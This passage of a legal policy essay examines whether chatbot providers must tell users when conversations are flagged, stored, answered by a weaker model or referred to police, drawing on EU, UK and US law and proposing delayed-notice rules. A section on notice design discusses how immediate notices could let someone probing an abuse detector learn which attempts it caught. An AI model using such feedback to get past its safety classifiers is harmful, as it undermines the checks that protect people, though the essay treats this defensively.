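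The Investigatory Powers Tribunal uses a variant called Counsel to the Tribunal. These lawyers assist the judges rather than represent the complainant, and Singh compares them to counsel in a public inquiry. They can cross-examine the agency's witnesses in closed hearings, argue that the complainant should see a document or a summary of it, and point out legal errors after the decision. But the Tribunal chooses whether to appoint them.

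In the novelist's case, such a lawyer might read the whole file and notice that the man with the rifle speaks in dialogue and appears in numbered chapters, but they would not know about a publishing contract that the file doesn't mention. The American rules partly address this by letting the special advocate send the complainant written questions, provided the questions reveal no secrets. A novelist can also explain in the complaint that they write thrillers, but they would first have to guess that their writing caused the trouble.

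### Depending on the agency's honesty

Critics often worry about capture, in which overseers who work closely with an agency come to share its outlook. Britain's early record gave them good reason to worry. The Home Office still provides the Tribunal's money, premises and staff, although a different minister has recommended its members since 2023. The adverse rulings of the past decade are evidence against capture. But even independent judges can reach the wrong result if the agency misleads them.

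British agencies have failed more than once to be candid with the bodies that oversee them. Singh and Lieven, sitting as Tribunal judges, recalled a January 2023 finding that the security service MI5 had breached its duty to be candid about how it handled data. That finding led a campaign group to ask the Tribunal to reopen its 2016 and 2018 conclusions in another case. In Northern Ireland, the police kept the Commissioner's inspectors from learning about two covert operations against journalists, in 2018 and 2023. According to Computer Weekly's *Northern Ireland police kept inspectors in dark over surveillance of journalists*, they told the inspectors only in 2025, after the operations had become public.

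The most serious case concerns an MI5 informant known as Agent X. In July 2026, IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) announced that an inquiry into false evidence given to the High Court and the Tribunal had found serious and systemic failures at MI5. The agency had told the judges that it had kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying who its agents are, but an officer had told a BBC journalist that X was one. The BBC could prove this because its journalist had taken part in the conversations. People who complain about secret surveillance usually have no such knowledge, so a false statement may go unchallenged.

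Singh answers that unannounced inspections keep agencies honest because they know inspectors may turn up and look. That probably deters an agency from falsely denying that a file exists. Inspections help less if the inspectors don't know which operation to ask about, as in Northern Ireland. Automatic logs that the agency can't alter would make inspectors less dependent on what it tells them.

### Technical knowledge

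Judges may also struggle to understand the systems they inspect. All the Tribunal's members are lawyers. A file on the novelist might contain only a classifier's score of 0.93, and a lawyer can't tell from that number whether the classifier often mistakes fiction for planning. To find out, someone would have to test the classifier on other thrillers.

In Britain, the Commissioner, rather than the Tribunal, has a panel of technical advisers, but the Tribunal can ask the Commissioner for any help it needs. The panel has developed a framework for assessing the use of AI, covered in an IPCO newsletter (2025). This arrangement should work well if the judges recognise when a complaint raises a technical question. They may not in an ordinary complaint, because the agency describes its own software and the complainant has never heard of it.

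### Removing the overseers

A government that dislikes an oversight body can also remove its members. In January 2025, the Trump administration dismissed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews American counterterrorism programmes. That left one member, too few for the board to conduct formal business. Two of the dismissed members sued. A federal judge ruled in May that their removal was unlawful, but an appeals court suspended that ruling in July.

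The dismissals affect Europeans too. Executive Order 14086 asks the board to review every year whether the civil liberties officer and the Data Protection Review Court handle complaints properly and get the information they need. Complainants can't judge this from the replies they receive, because those two bodies send everyone the same one. The General Court's ruling in Latombe's case doesn't settle how much the dismissals matter, because the court assessed the European Commission's decision on the facts of July 2023, before the dismissals.

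The judges of the Data Protection Review Court are better protected from dismissal than the board's members were. The Attorney General can dismiss them only for causes such as misconduct or incapacity. The European Commission must also monitor American law and can suspend the data agreement if data protection gets worse, which gives the US government an economic reason not to interfere with the judges. But the Attorney General made the regulation that protects them and can change it, and a president can revoke the order behind it.

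British law makes removal much harder. Members of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal serve for five years, and the King can remove them only if both Houses of Parliament ask. But they can be reappointed, so a member who wants another term has some reason to avoid offending the government. The justice minister recommends appointments on the advice of a panel chaired by the Tribunal's president, which makes it harder for the government to reward or punish a particular member.

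## Which legal rules bind a private AI provider

Surveillance law requires governments to notify people, answer challenges and open secret files to inspectors. OpenAI and Anthropic could reasonably object that they are companies, not governments. Nobody has to use a chatbot, users accept terms that mention monitoring, and anyone who dislikes those terms can switch to a competitor, which is easier than leaving the reach of their own police.

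But users can only leave over practices they know about. Providers announce that they monitor conversations, so people who object to monitoring in general can avoid the service. The novelist may accept monitoring but object strongly to being on file as a possible gunman, and will not know to leave without being told about the flag. Closing the account would not necessarily remove the record either.

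### Employers who watch in secret

The European Court of Human Rights has considered secret monitoring by private companies in two employment cases. The European Convention on Human Rights binds only states, so employees can't sue their employer there, but they can complain that their country's courts failed to protect them.

*Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) concerned an engineer who opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company, which banned personal use of its computers, recorded his messages for about a week. When he denied using the account privately, it produced a 45-page transcript that included intimate messages to his fiancée. It then dismissed him, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

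The Strasbourg judges found, by 11 votes to 6, that those courts had not protected his rights under Article 8. He knew about the ban on personal use, but the Romanian courts had not established whether the company had warned him that it might monitor his messages and read them. The judgment lists what a national court should check:

1. Did the employer say clearly, in advance, that it might monitor people and how?
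2. How far did the monitoring go, how long did it last, and how many people saw the results?
3. Did the employer have legitimate reasons? Reading the content of messages needs weightier ones.
4. Would a less intrusive method have worked?
5. What happened to the employee, and how did the employer use the results?
6. Were there safeguards, especially against reading messages without warning that this could happen?

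*López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019) shows when a company may skip the warning. A supermarket manager had noticed losses of up to about €25,000 a month. The company told staff about the visible cameras it put up at the doors, but not about the hidden ones over the tills. After ten days of filming, it dismissed 14 employees for theft. The court accepted this by 14 votes to 3 because the company had a reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct, filmed an area open to the public, stopped once it had identified those responsible, and used the footage only to deal with the thefts. The judges added that a slight suspicion would not have been enough, and that only an overriding public or private interest could justify not telling staff beforehand.

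Large chatbot providers would probably pass the first check in *Bărbulescu*, because they state publicly that staff may read flagged conversations. They would find it harder to rely on *López Ribalda*, because they scan all users' conversations all the time and suspect hardly any of those users.

Employees are an imperfect comparison for chatbot users. They depend on their employer for a living and can't easily leave, so they have a stronger claim to protection than most users. An employer also has no need to read private messages, whereas a chatbot has to process the novelist's text to answer it. On the other hand, people probably tell a chatbot things they would never say at a supermarket till. The biggest difference is that the engineer and the cashiers all found out about the monitoring, because their employers used the evidence to dismiss them. Neither judgment therefore establishes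 a company's duties to someone it monitors and clears without ever telling them.

### What a European user can ask to see

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds companies directly. Under Articles 13 and 14, a company must tell people why it processes their data, who may receive it, and how long it will be kept. The company can do this for everyone at once in a privacy policy. If that policy already covers flagged chats, these articles don't require the company to tell a novelist that their chapter has been flagged.

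Article 15, the right of access, is more useful. Anyone can ask a company whether it holds data about them and get a copy. The company normally has a month to answer and can't charge for the first copy. People don't have to give a reason or show that they were flagged, so the novelist could send every provider the same request each January. This avoids the problem that defeated the plaintiffs in *Clapper*, but only for people who think to ask.

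The right of access probably covers flags and risk scores. In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant in Ireland asked to see his examination script, and the EU's Court of Justice held that the examiner's comments were his personal data because they assessed him. A classifier's score for the courthouse chapter is similar. A provider might cite an earlier ruling, *YS* (2014), in which the court held that officials' legal analysis of an immigration application was not personal data. That ruling could help the provider withhold a reviewer's reasoning about how the usage policy applies, but it would be hard to extend to a score attached to someone's account.

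In *Pankki S* (2023), an employee of a Finnish bank who was also its customer learned that colleagues had looked at his customer data. The court held that he could find out when and why they had done so, but not normally who they were. By the same reasoning, the novelist could ask whether anyone at the provider had opened the chapter after it was flagged.

In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the court held that people can normally learn exactly who received their data, rather than just the kind of recipient. It is less clear whether this covers referrals to the police, because the GDPR doesn't count a public authority as a recipient if it gets data in the course of a particular inquiry. A company that contacts the police on its own initiative may do so before any inquiry exists. In that case, the novelist could argue that the police were a recipient, but the argument might fail.

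### Limits on automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone when they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the decision and demand that a human step in. An automatic ban could qualify if it cut a novelist off from months of work, but storing a chat for longer probably would not.

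Companies can try to avoid the rule on automated decisions by having a person make the final decision. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a German credit agency argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. The Court of Justice held that calculating a score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The court wanted to close a gap that arises when one company scores and another decides. That gap doesn't exist when one provider both scores and reviews, but the reasoning could still be used against a provider whose reviewers approve nearly everything the classifier sends them.

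In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a closer case, in which Uber had closed drivers' accounts after its software flagged the drivers for fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court thought their involvement was little more than symbolic and treated the closures as automated decisions.

People affected by such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the credit agency had to explain, in terms she could understand, how it had actually used her data to reach the result. Showing how different data would have changed the outcome might be enough, but handing over a formula would not. If the provider told the novelist that removing the dates and the rifle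 would have prevented the flag, the novelist would know to mention chapter eleven.

There has been dispute over whether this explanation is available for lesser automated decisions. Metikoš (2023) describes the rule's scope as unclear, because it may cover every automated decision or only those under Article 22. On the narrow reading, the novelist could get the score but not the logic behind it.

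### Permitted secrecy and collective actions

The GDPR lets countries restrict these rights by law to protect national security, criminal investigations or the rights of others, as far as is necessary and proportionate. A company can't create such an exception in its own privacy policy. OpenAI and Anthropic provide their European services through Irish subsidiaries, and Irish law allows a company to withhold data where necessary to prevent or investigate crime. That could justify silence about an active referral, but it would be hard to apply to a flag that a reviewer has already dismissed.

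Trade secrets can also limit what people see. In *Dun and Bradstreet*, the court held that a company relying on trade secrets must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much to disclose. This gives an outside body a role similar to that of oversight bodies in surveillance law, except that here someone must first make a request.

A user who gets no proper answer can complain to a data protection authority or go to court, or have a non-profit organisation do either for them. Countries may also let organisations act on their own initiative. Germany does, and in two cases against Meta, in 2022 and 2024, the Court of Justice held that a consumer association could sue over missing information without identifying anyone affected. As in an abstract challenge to state surveillance, an association could argue in court that a provider tells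 users too little about flags.

### What the Digital Services Act adds

The GDPR mostly waits for people to ask. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes some companies speak first. Under Article 17 of the text published by the Council of the European Union (2022), a hosting service, meaning one that stores information at a user's request, must send the user a statement of reasons when it:

- hides, demotes or removes what the user provided
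- stops payments
- suspends or ends the service, wholly or in part
- suspends or closes the account

The statement must give the facts behind the decision, the rule the user broke, whether software was involved and how to seek redress. The user must receive it by the time the restriction starts. OpenAI's general policy is that it "may notify" people, but it has less choice about this for any part of ChatGPT that counts as hosting.

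The list doesn't include longer storage, human reading or referrals. A switch to a weaker model might count as suspending the service in part. The provider could reply that the user still got an answer, and that the switch was a precaution, not a finding that anyone had broken a rule. OpenAI doesn't seem to define suspension very narrowly. In its DSA statistics for 2025, it counted warnings as suspensions of the service, though perhaps only because the EU's template had no better place for them.

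Article 18 requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly when it learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, including a crime that is only likely to happen. Where the article applies, OpenAI's threshold of "imminent and credible" may therefore be too high for Europe. The service must also hand over all the relevant information it has. That goes against Cheon and colleagues' advice to send as little as necessary, but it might have helped the Brazilian farmer whose lawyer complained that ChatGPT's replies were missing. Article 18 doesn't mention telling the user.

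Articles 20 and 21 create two routes for complaints that only online platforms have to offer. A platform is a hosting service that also spreads users' information to the public. It must let users complain for free for at least six months, and it can't use software alone to decide complaints. The six months start when the platform informs the user, so the period doesn't run while the company stays silent.

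The user can then take the dispute to a certified body independent of the platform. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and the process costs the user little or nothing. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees, but it doesn't have to follow the decision. The last requirement of contestability, the power to correct, is therefore left to the courts.

### Which parts of a chatbot the Act covers

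Like the Stored Communications Act, the DSA predates ChatGPT, and it is unclear how much of the service the DSA covers. OpenAI's report for 2025 lists ChatGPT, its search function, the catalogue of GPTs, the developer forum and the first version of the video generator Sora. The report for 2024 was more specific about ChatGPT itself, where OpenAI reported terminating accounts for breaches of law or policy and moderating particular features.

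Anthropic is vaguer, reporting that only "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall within the Act without listing them. Search is presumably one of them, since Anthropic describes blocking web addresses through an outside search provider. Users can't tell from the report whether Article 17 protects them in an ordinary chat.

In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores users' prompts and custom GPTs. The argument is fairly strong for saved chats, which users expect to find again later, but weaker for text that a provider keeps only for its own safety checks, since the user never asked for that storage. Lorente and Gardhouse also argue that search engines in general are hosting services, though they acknowledge that scholars have not reached a consensus.

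The European Commission announced on 31 August 2026 that it had designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU can be designated. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists about 185.6 million such users for ChatGPT search for the six months to September 2026. Anthropic reported numbers "well below" the threshold for the six months to October 2025.

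According to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, OpenAI must assess and reduce risks, including those to fundamental rights, by January 2027. It must also undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act (DSA) rests on its search function, and it remains open whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating chat as a "related system" that the risk assessment has to cover. If the assessment does cover chat, auditors could examine, without waiting for a complaint, how often the monitoring flags innocent people.

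But the new status doesn't make a private chat a hosting service or a platform. The table compares the novelist's position with that of someone who publishes a custom GPT for others to use.

| DSA rule | Who must follow it | Private chat | GPT in the public store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for restrictions (Article 17) | Hosting services | Arguable | Very probably |
| Reports of threats to life (Article 18) | Hosting services | Arguable | Very probably |
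| Complaints and outside dispute settlement (Articles 20 and 21) | Online platforms | Probably not | Probably |
| Risk assessment and audits | Very large platforms and search engines | Search yes, the rest open | Open |

OpenAI tells EU users that they can challenge "certain" moderation decisions under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, which applies to online platforms. The GPT Store is more likely to count as a platform than private chats are, because it shows GPTs to the public. It might still be exempt, since the Act excludes a public feature that is only a minor and inseparable part of another service.

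### Danny Mekić's missing account

One Dutch user has already tested these laws against a restriction he was not told about, as Leerssen (2024) describes in *The DSA’s first shadow banning case*. In autumn 2023, Danny Mekić, a legal academic with more than 20,000 followers on X, posted criticism of an EU proposal against child sexual abuse material. Other users then told him they were having trouble finding his account, but X had not told him anything.

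Mekić wrote several emails. After a month, X sent a general description of its automated systems but neither confirmed nor denied that it had restricted him. In January 2024 its lawyers admitted that it had. His posts about the law against abuse material had triggered a restriction meant for the material itself, and X had lifted it after an internal review.

He sued without a lawyer under a European small claims procedure and asked for $1.87, the share of his subscription that covered the period. On 5 July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X had breached Article 17. A company has to give reasons without being asked, so answering his repeated emails was too late. X argued that explaining every such measure would be disproportionate. Leerssen accepts that explanations can be costly and can help spammers, but the judge rejected X's argument because the Act exempts only deceptive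 bulk advertising and official orders.

X had also relied on a contract clause that let it change users' access to features. The court refused to apply the clause because, under EU consumer law, terms that let a company alter its service without a valid reason don't bind consumers. This part of the ruling may matter more for chatbots than Article 17 does, because it doesn't depend on whether a chat counts as hosting. A paying subscriber whose answers a provider secretly weakened could make much the same argument.

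In a separate case, Mekić used the GDPR to demand his data. X continued to contest the case, and Leiden University's *Danny Mekić and X back in court* (2025) quotes him as saying the company "doesn't want to be transparent". In an expert opinion on the appeal, *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG*, the Amsterdam researchers Irion, Leerssen and Metikos concluded that access to personal data created only limited risks of people evading moderation.

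On 14 April 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to give extensive access to personal data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to disclose user data* (2026). Two members of the Dutch parliament asked who would make sure that X obeyed, since it had refused before, and requested an independent analysis of what the ruling meant for other users (Tweede Kamer, 2026).

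Mekić learned of his restriction because other people noticed that his account had disappeared from search, which anyone can check by typing in a name. Leerssen warns that users will find it harder to prove subtler measures, such as showing a post to fewer people, and may depend on regulators and auditors. The novelist has even less evidence, because no follower can notice that a private chat is on file. Mekić, a legal expert, also needed two and a half years after his account disappeared to get an order for his data.

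Leerssen mentions a larger award of €27,279.03, which the Belgian politician Tom Vandendriessche won from Meta under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions for restrictions that the company had not disclosed. Organisations can also bring these cases. The Dutch group Bits of Freedom won a DSA ruling against Meta over the choice of feeds on Facebook and Instagram, and Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026) reported in March that the group had also won the appeal.

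### Notice after a report of child abuse

The proposal that Mekić criticised contains something that no other law discussed here has: a duty on companies to tell users about reports they have made against them. The European Commission published it in May 2022. Under the original text, a provider that found possible child sexual abuse would proceed as follows:

1. It reports the material to a new EU Centre, which checks the report before passing it to the police.
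2. If the Centre finds the report manifestly unfounded, the provider tells the user without undue delay.
3. Otherwise the provider waits three months and then tells the user, unless the Centre has passed on a request from the police for more time.
4. The police can ask for as long as they need to protect their work, up to 18 months.
5. The notice sets out the main content of the report, how the provider came across the material, what has happened since, if the provider knows, and how to complain to a national authority.

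This design addresses several weaknesses of older notification laws. People the Centre clears are notified first, and others are notified by default unless somebody asks to extend the delay. The police don't need a judge's approval to delay notice, but the 18-month limit stops them from postponing it indefinitely.

Many people oppose the proposal for other reasons, including that it would let authorities order companies to search private messages. Leerssen regards the restriction on Mekić as a good example of how badly such detection can go wrong. The European Parliament adopted its position in November 2023, but the governments in the Council agreed theirs only in November 2025, and the two were still negotiating in early 2026. The proposal covers hosting and messaging services, so its effect on chatbots would again depend partly on whether a chat counts as hosting. The proposal would not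 cover a report about a planned shooting.

### What users agree to

Where no statute applies, users depend on the contract. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, read the terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT as they stood in November 2025. All six providers said they used automated filtering or detection, but none explained the methods. All threatened to suspend or end the service if users broke the rules, without saying which breach led to which penalty. Four offered some form of human intervention in those decisions.

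Claude's terms included a third penalty, degrading the service, but didn't explain what that involved. All the companies reserved the right to change their services without notice. Users who accept such terms can foresee very little of what they are agreeing to.

Pandit and colleagues think the terms may be unfair under EU law, where the test is based on good faith and whether a contract creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. No court has ruled on these terms, but X lost a case in Amsterdam over a clause of the same general kind.

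### The United States

American users have fewer rights. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, and the U.S. Supreme Court has held since *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921) that it doesn't cover searches by private parties. The First Amendment also doesn't stop a company from banning a user over the content of a thriller.

The Fourth Amendment's limits on searches can apply to a private company when it acts for the government. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules allowed but did not require private railways to test workers for drugs. The Court still treated the tests as government searches, because the government had removed legal obstacles to them and made clear that it wanted them done and the results shared. Courts generally treat scanning for child abuse images as the provider's own choice rather than a government search,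 because federal law requires providers to report what they find but explicitly does not require them to look.

Without a warrant, the police also can't search much further than the company did. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), the Supreme Court let federal agents re-examine a parcel that delivery staff had already opened. Appeals courts disagree about files that only software has checked. The Sixth Circuit ruled in 2020 that police didn't need a warrant to open images that Google had matched by hash and no employee had viewed, but the Ninth Circuit required one in 2021. Having an employee read the novelist's chapter makes a mistaken referral less likely, but if the employee makes the mistake anyway, the police can more easily read the chapter without a warrant.

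The First Amendment also limits threats from officials. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that a regulator may not coerce companies into punishing someone's speech on the government's behalf. If an American official threatened OpenAI with penalties unless it reported everyone who wrote about shooting judges, users could argue that the government was responsible for the reports.

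AI users would have difficulty proving that the government was behind a provider's decision to flag them. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing because they couldn't trace particular restrictions to particular officials. Those users knew about the restrictions, so proof would be even harder for AI users who never learn they were flagged.

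The remaining constraints are contract and consumer law. If a provider breaks a clear promise about privacy, users can sue for breach of contract, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices. But these promises are seldom clear enough to cover a flag. Federal law has no general right of access like the one in the GDPR. California, however, gives residents a right to see data that large companies hold about them, and its attorney general concluded in 2022 that this includes inferences a company draws itself. A Californian novelist could therefore ask for the classifier's score, subject to exceptions such as trade secrets.

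Newer American laws focus on getting help to people in danger. Since 1 January 2026, California has required companies that run companion chatbots (those that can meet a user's social needs) to have a published protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts. If a user expresses such thoughts, the company must refer them to a crisis service. From July 2027, it must also report each year how many of these referrals it made, without identifying anyone. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) links to a protocol of this kind for Claude.

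Like the message that Canada's bill C-34 would require for threats of violence, the crisis message shows users that the software detected something in what they wrote. It doesn't tell them whether the company also keeps a record of the exchange or lets an employee read it. California's law requires the company to detect these conversations but gives people who never meant to hurt themselves no way to correct any such record.

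## Which remedy suits which kind of flag

No law discussed so far clearly requires a provider to tell the novelist about a flag on a private chat. Providers could still offer a remedy, and lawmakers could require one. The five main options are to tell the user at once, tell the user later, show people their file on request, let an outside body investigate complaints without confirming whether the user was flagged, and have outside auditors check a sample of flags.

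The best remedy depends mostly on what users lose by not knowing they were flagged, and on whether anyone still needs the flag to be secret. The table applies these two tests to five kinds of flag.

| Kind of flag | Tell at once | Tell later | Access on request | Complaint without confirmation | Outside audit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed at once | Safe for most users, but of little use | Little use if the record is gone | Yes, until deletion | No use | Yes | Deletion can hide a slow pattern |
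| Stored or read by a person | Helps people test the detector | Yes, in a quarterly message | Yes | Little use | Yes | Answering worried users |
| Answered with a weaker model | Yes | Too late | Too late | No use | Yes, for error rates | Visible safeguards may have to be broader |
| Part of an investigation of organised misuse | No | Yes, once the case closes | Once the case closes | Yes, until then | Yes | Vetted reviewers |
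| Referred to the police | Usually not | Yes, on a default date | From that date | Yes, until then | Yes, every case | Reviewers' time, and some risk of warning a dangerous person |

### How notice can help people test a detector

A notice is most useful to somebody who is testing the detector when it is immediate and specific.

Suppose someone makes twenty attempts to get past a provider's abuse detector. If the provider answers each with a yes or a no, there are 2²⁰ possible sets of answers, or more than a million, and the person learns exactly which attempts the detector caught. If the provider instead sends one message at the end of the quarter, saying that it kept at least one conversation for a safety check, there are only two possible outcomes, because the message either comes or doesn't. By then the provider may also have changed the detector.

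Vague notices make it harder for honest users to dispute a flag. A novelist who learns only that the provider kept "at least one conversation" can't explain which chapter it was. If a user disputes the flag, the provider could have a person read the conversation and then give the user the details. Someone testing the detector could also dispute flags, but only one at a time, with a person reading each attempt.

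### Flags that a reviewer dismisses

In the earlier illustration of 10 million conversations, 100 of them dangerous, reviewers dismissed about 9,800 false flags and, by mistake, four or five true ones. If the provider notified everyone whose flag it had dismissed, about one recipient in 2,000 would be dangerous. Nobody would be investigating that person anyway, because the reviewer had closed the case, so the risk of tipping someone off is a poor reason to withhold these notices.

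Immediate notice still has little value. The reviewer has already agreed with the novelist, so there is no decision to overturn, and thousands of people would get a needlessly alarming message. If one in twenty wrote back and staff spent ten minutes answering each person, that would take about 80 hours.

The record of the flag can still hurt the novelist. The provider could delete the text and the score 90 days after a dismissal and stop counting the flag towards the account's history. Instagram strikes expire after one year, according to the Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), even though they are for posts that Meta decided broke its rules. There seems to be little reason to keep a dismissed flag for longer than that.

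Deleting dismissed flags can hide a pattern, because ten dismissed questions from the same person may together look like planning. A provider could keep a flag longer if a reviewer recorded a remaining concern, but that flag would no longer count as immediately dismissed.

### Conversations that staff read or the provider keeps

Longer storage and human reading don't change the answer the user gets, so delaying notice does the user little harm. A quarterly message would suit most cases, along with a page in account settings that lists which conversations the provider has kept past the normal period and whether a person has opened them. Anthropic already gives some business customers access logs, so the record-keeping is possible. The page should update no more often than the message, or people could check after every attempt whether they had been flagged.

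Access on request works well for people who want to know more, though few people will think to ask. US patients, for example, can request a list of disclosures of their health information. In Europe, the right of access probably covers much of this already. Companies may refuse manifestly excessive requests, which limits the use of this right to test a detector.

The argument against tipping off users applies only while a reviewer is still deciding what to do. If the review takes two weeks, the provider can leave that conversation out of its message to the user until the next quarter. Refusing to confirm or deny a flag would be a strange choice here, since a plain answer would do no harm in nearly every case.

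The main drawback of notifying users is that some will be upset to learn that an employee read about their divorce, and some will write less freely afterwards. That may be unpleasant for the provider, but it is a poor reason not to tell them.

### Answers from a weaker model

Delayed notice doesn't work when a flagged user gets a weakened answer, because people rely on answers straight away. An engineer who gets worse code on Monday may have built a week's work on it by Friday. The provider should tell the user in the reply itself that a different model answered, and name the broad category of risk.

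The objection that notice would tip users off is weak here too, because a refusal also shows users that they have hit a limit, and providers refuse requests all the time. The better argument for silence is Anthropic's point about Fable 5, that visible safeguards catch more innocent requests. If that is right, some researchers will lose access to the stronger model because users are told when they lose it. But those researchers will know, so they can rephrase, complain or use another product, which they couldn't do if they unknowingly got a deliberately bad answer.

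Users also need a way to send a complaint that a person will read, at least when they are switched repeatedly. Auditors can estimate how many switches were mistaken, which thumbs-down buttons can't measure.

### Investigations of organised misuse

The tipping-off argument is strongest when the provider is still investigating a network of accounts. Suppose a group runs forty accounts to write scam messages, and the provider is working out how they are connected. Notifying one account would warn the whole group. Giving users access to their flag records on request would be nearly as bad, since the group could make a request from every account.

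Innocent people can get caught up in such a case. The novelist might write in a café whose internet connection the group also uses, and so become the forty-first account. A complaint to an outside body makes sense here. Its reviewer would read the file, see that the café was the only link, and order the provider to drop the novelist from the investigation, without explaining the reason to the novelist.

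The need for secrecy usually ends when the provider bans the accounts, because then the group knows. Companies often publicise these cases themselves, as OpenAI did after disrupting an Iranian government disinformation operation in 2024. The provider could then notify the people it investigated and cleared. If a case stays open without any bans, the outside body could ask every six months whether anyone is still working on it.

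### Banks as the opposite model

US banks, by contrast, may not tell customers when they report them for suspicious transactions. Congress added this ban in 1992 to the rules under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which made banks keep records on their customers and report certain transactions. The ban has no end date, and it applies even if the suspicion was wrong. The law also protects banks from being sued over a report. The U.S. Supreme Court had upheld the Act in 1974, partly because it did not let the government look through the records without legal process. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) treats the Act as an instructive precedent for AI.

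In 2017, 19 financial institutions surveyed by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports. Among the institutions that tracked follow-up inquiries from law enforcement, the median institution received them on 4% of its reports.

That figure probably understates how useful the reports are, because investigators can search the national database without contacting the bank. A trade group also has an interest in showing that its members' paperwork is wasted. But these numbers don't show how many of the reports concerned innocent people, and the customers can't help because they don't know they were reported. Finding reports that should not have been filed took an outside body with access to the files. The Law Commission of England and Wales examined a sample of British reports for a 2019 review and found some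 that fell short of even the low legal threshold for suspicion.

There is no good evidence on whether the secrecy itself helps catch more criminals. International standards require countries to ban banks from tipping off customers, so there are hardly any countries without a ban to compare against.

The argument for secrecy is stronger for bank reports than for chatbot referrals. A launderer who hears of a report can move the money within minutes, and the investigation may take years. Police who hear that someone is about to shoot a judge should act within days, and if they arrest or visit the person, the referral is no longer secret. De Mello Barreto also warns that AI conversations can expose intimate thoughts that bank records don't, and might need stronger safeguards. A permanent ban on telling users would be hard to justify for a report that police investigated and dropped within a week.

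### Delayed notice after a referral, step by step

Suppose a provider mistakes the courthouse chapter for a real plan and reports the novelist to the police on 1 March. A workable rule could go like this:

1. On 1 March, the provider sends the police the relevant excerpts, including the chatbot's replies. It records what it sent, to whom and why, and gives an outside reviewer a copy of that record.
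2. It sets a date for notice, 30 May, which is 90 days after the referral. A month before, it reminds the police.
3. The police or the provider can ask to postpone, by up to 90 days at a time. They must write down how telling this particular user would obstruct an investigation, increase the danger or breach a legal duty of confidentiality. The outside reviewer has to consent.
4. If nobody asks, or the reviewer refuses, the novelist gets the notice on 30 May.
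5. After 18 months, the reviewer can agree to further delay only if the notice would endanger a particular person.
6. The novelist can dispute the referral within six months. Someone who had no part in the original decision answers within 30 days, and the novelist can then go to the outside reviewer, whose decision binds the provider.

The grounds for delay in step 3 come from Cheon and colleagues, who would also have companies record their reasons. They would require notice once the risk has ended, but they set no deadline and don't require anyone outside the company to agree to a delay. That is a serious gap, because the police don't have to report back, so a company may never learn that the risk has ended. With a default date, the user is notified unless somebody gives a reason for delay, so a forgotten case still leads to notice. The EU's proposal on child abuse reports also has a default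 date, but no outside reviewer.

The notice would give the date of the referral, the police force, the rule the provider applied and a copy of the text it sent. It would also say whether a person read the conversation first and explain how to dispute the decision. It would leave out the names of other people in the case, anything about police methods, and the classifier's threshold and score, which the novelist doesn't need in order to explain that the gunman is a fictional character.

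If the novelist turns out to be right, the provider has to delete the flag and the score from its own files, remove any strike, and take the chapter out of any data it uses to train classifiers. If it warned other companies, it also has to send them the correction. This could soon matter more, because the Oversight Board has recommended that social media companies share information about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence, and a mistake is much harder to undo once it has spread to other companies.

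The police file is the hardest part because the provider can't correct it. But the provider can write to the force that received the report, explain why the referral was a mistake, and ask for the letter to go in the file, so that an officer who finds the report two years later also finds the letter. The outside reviewer should keep one sealed copy of the original referral for a while so that the novelist has evidence for a claim against the provider.

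The main risk of this design is that it tips off a dangerous user whom the police wrongly cleared. When that user learns on 30 May that somebody reported them, they may become more careful, or angry enough to act. The reviewer can take this into account where there are signs of it, but will sometimes misjudge. If the police arrest a user, as in Florida, the notice adds little, and if they investigate for months, they ask for a postponement. I doubt that any rule can remove the risk without also leaving every innocent person uninformed.

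The staff costs look modest. At its recent rate, OpenAI would make roughly 800 referrals a year. If the outside reviewer spent half a day on each, that would take about 400 days a year, or two full-time jobs.

### Finding errors that no user can report

Even a good notice rule will miss mistakes, because some people won't reply, some will have closed their accounts, and for several kinds of flag the user hears nothing for months. An auditor can find mistakes without anyone complaining, by rereading a random sample of flags and counting the wrong ones.

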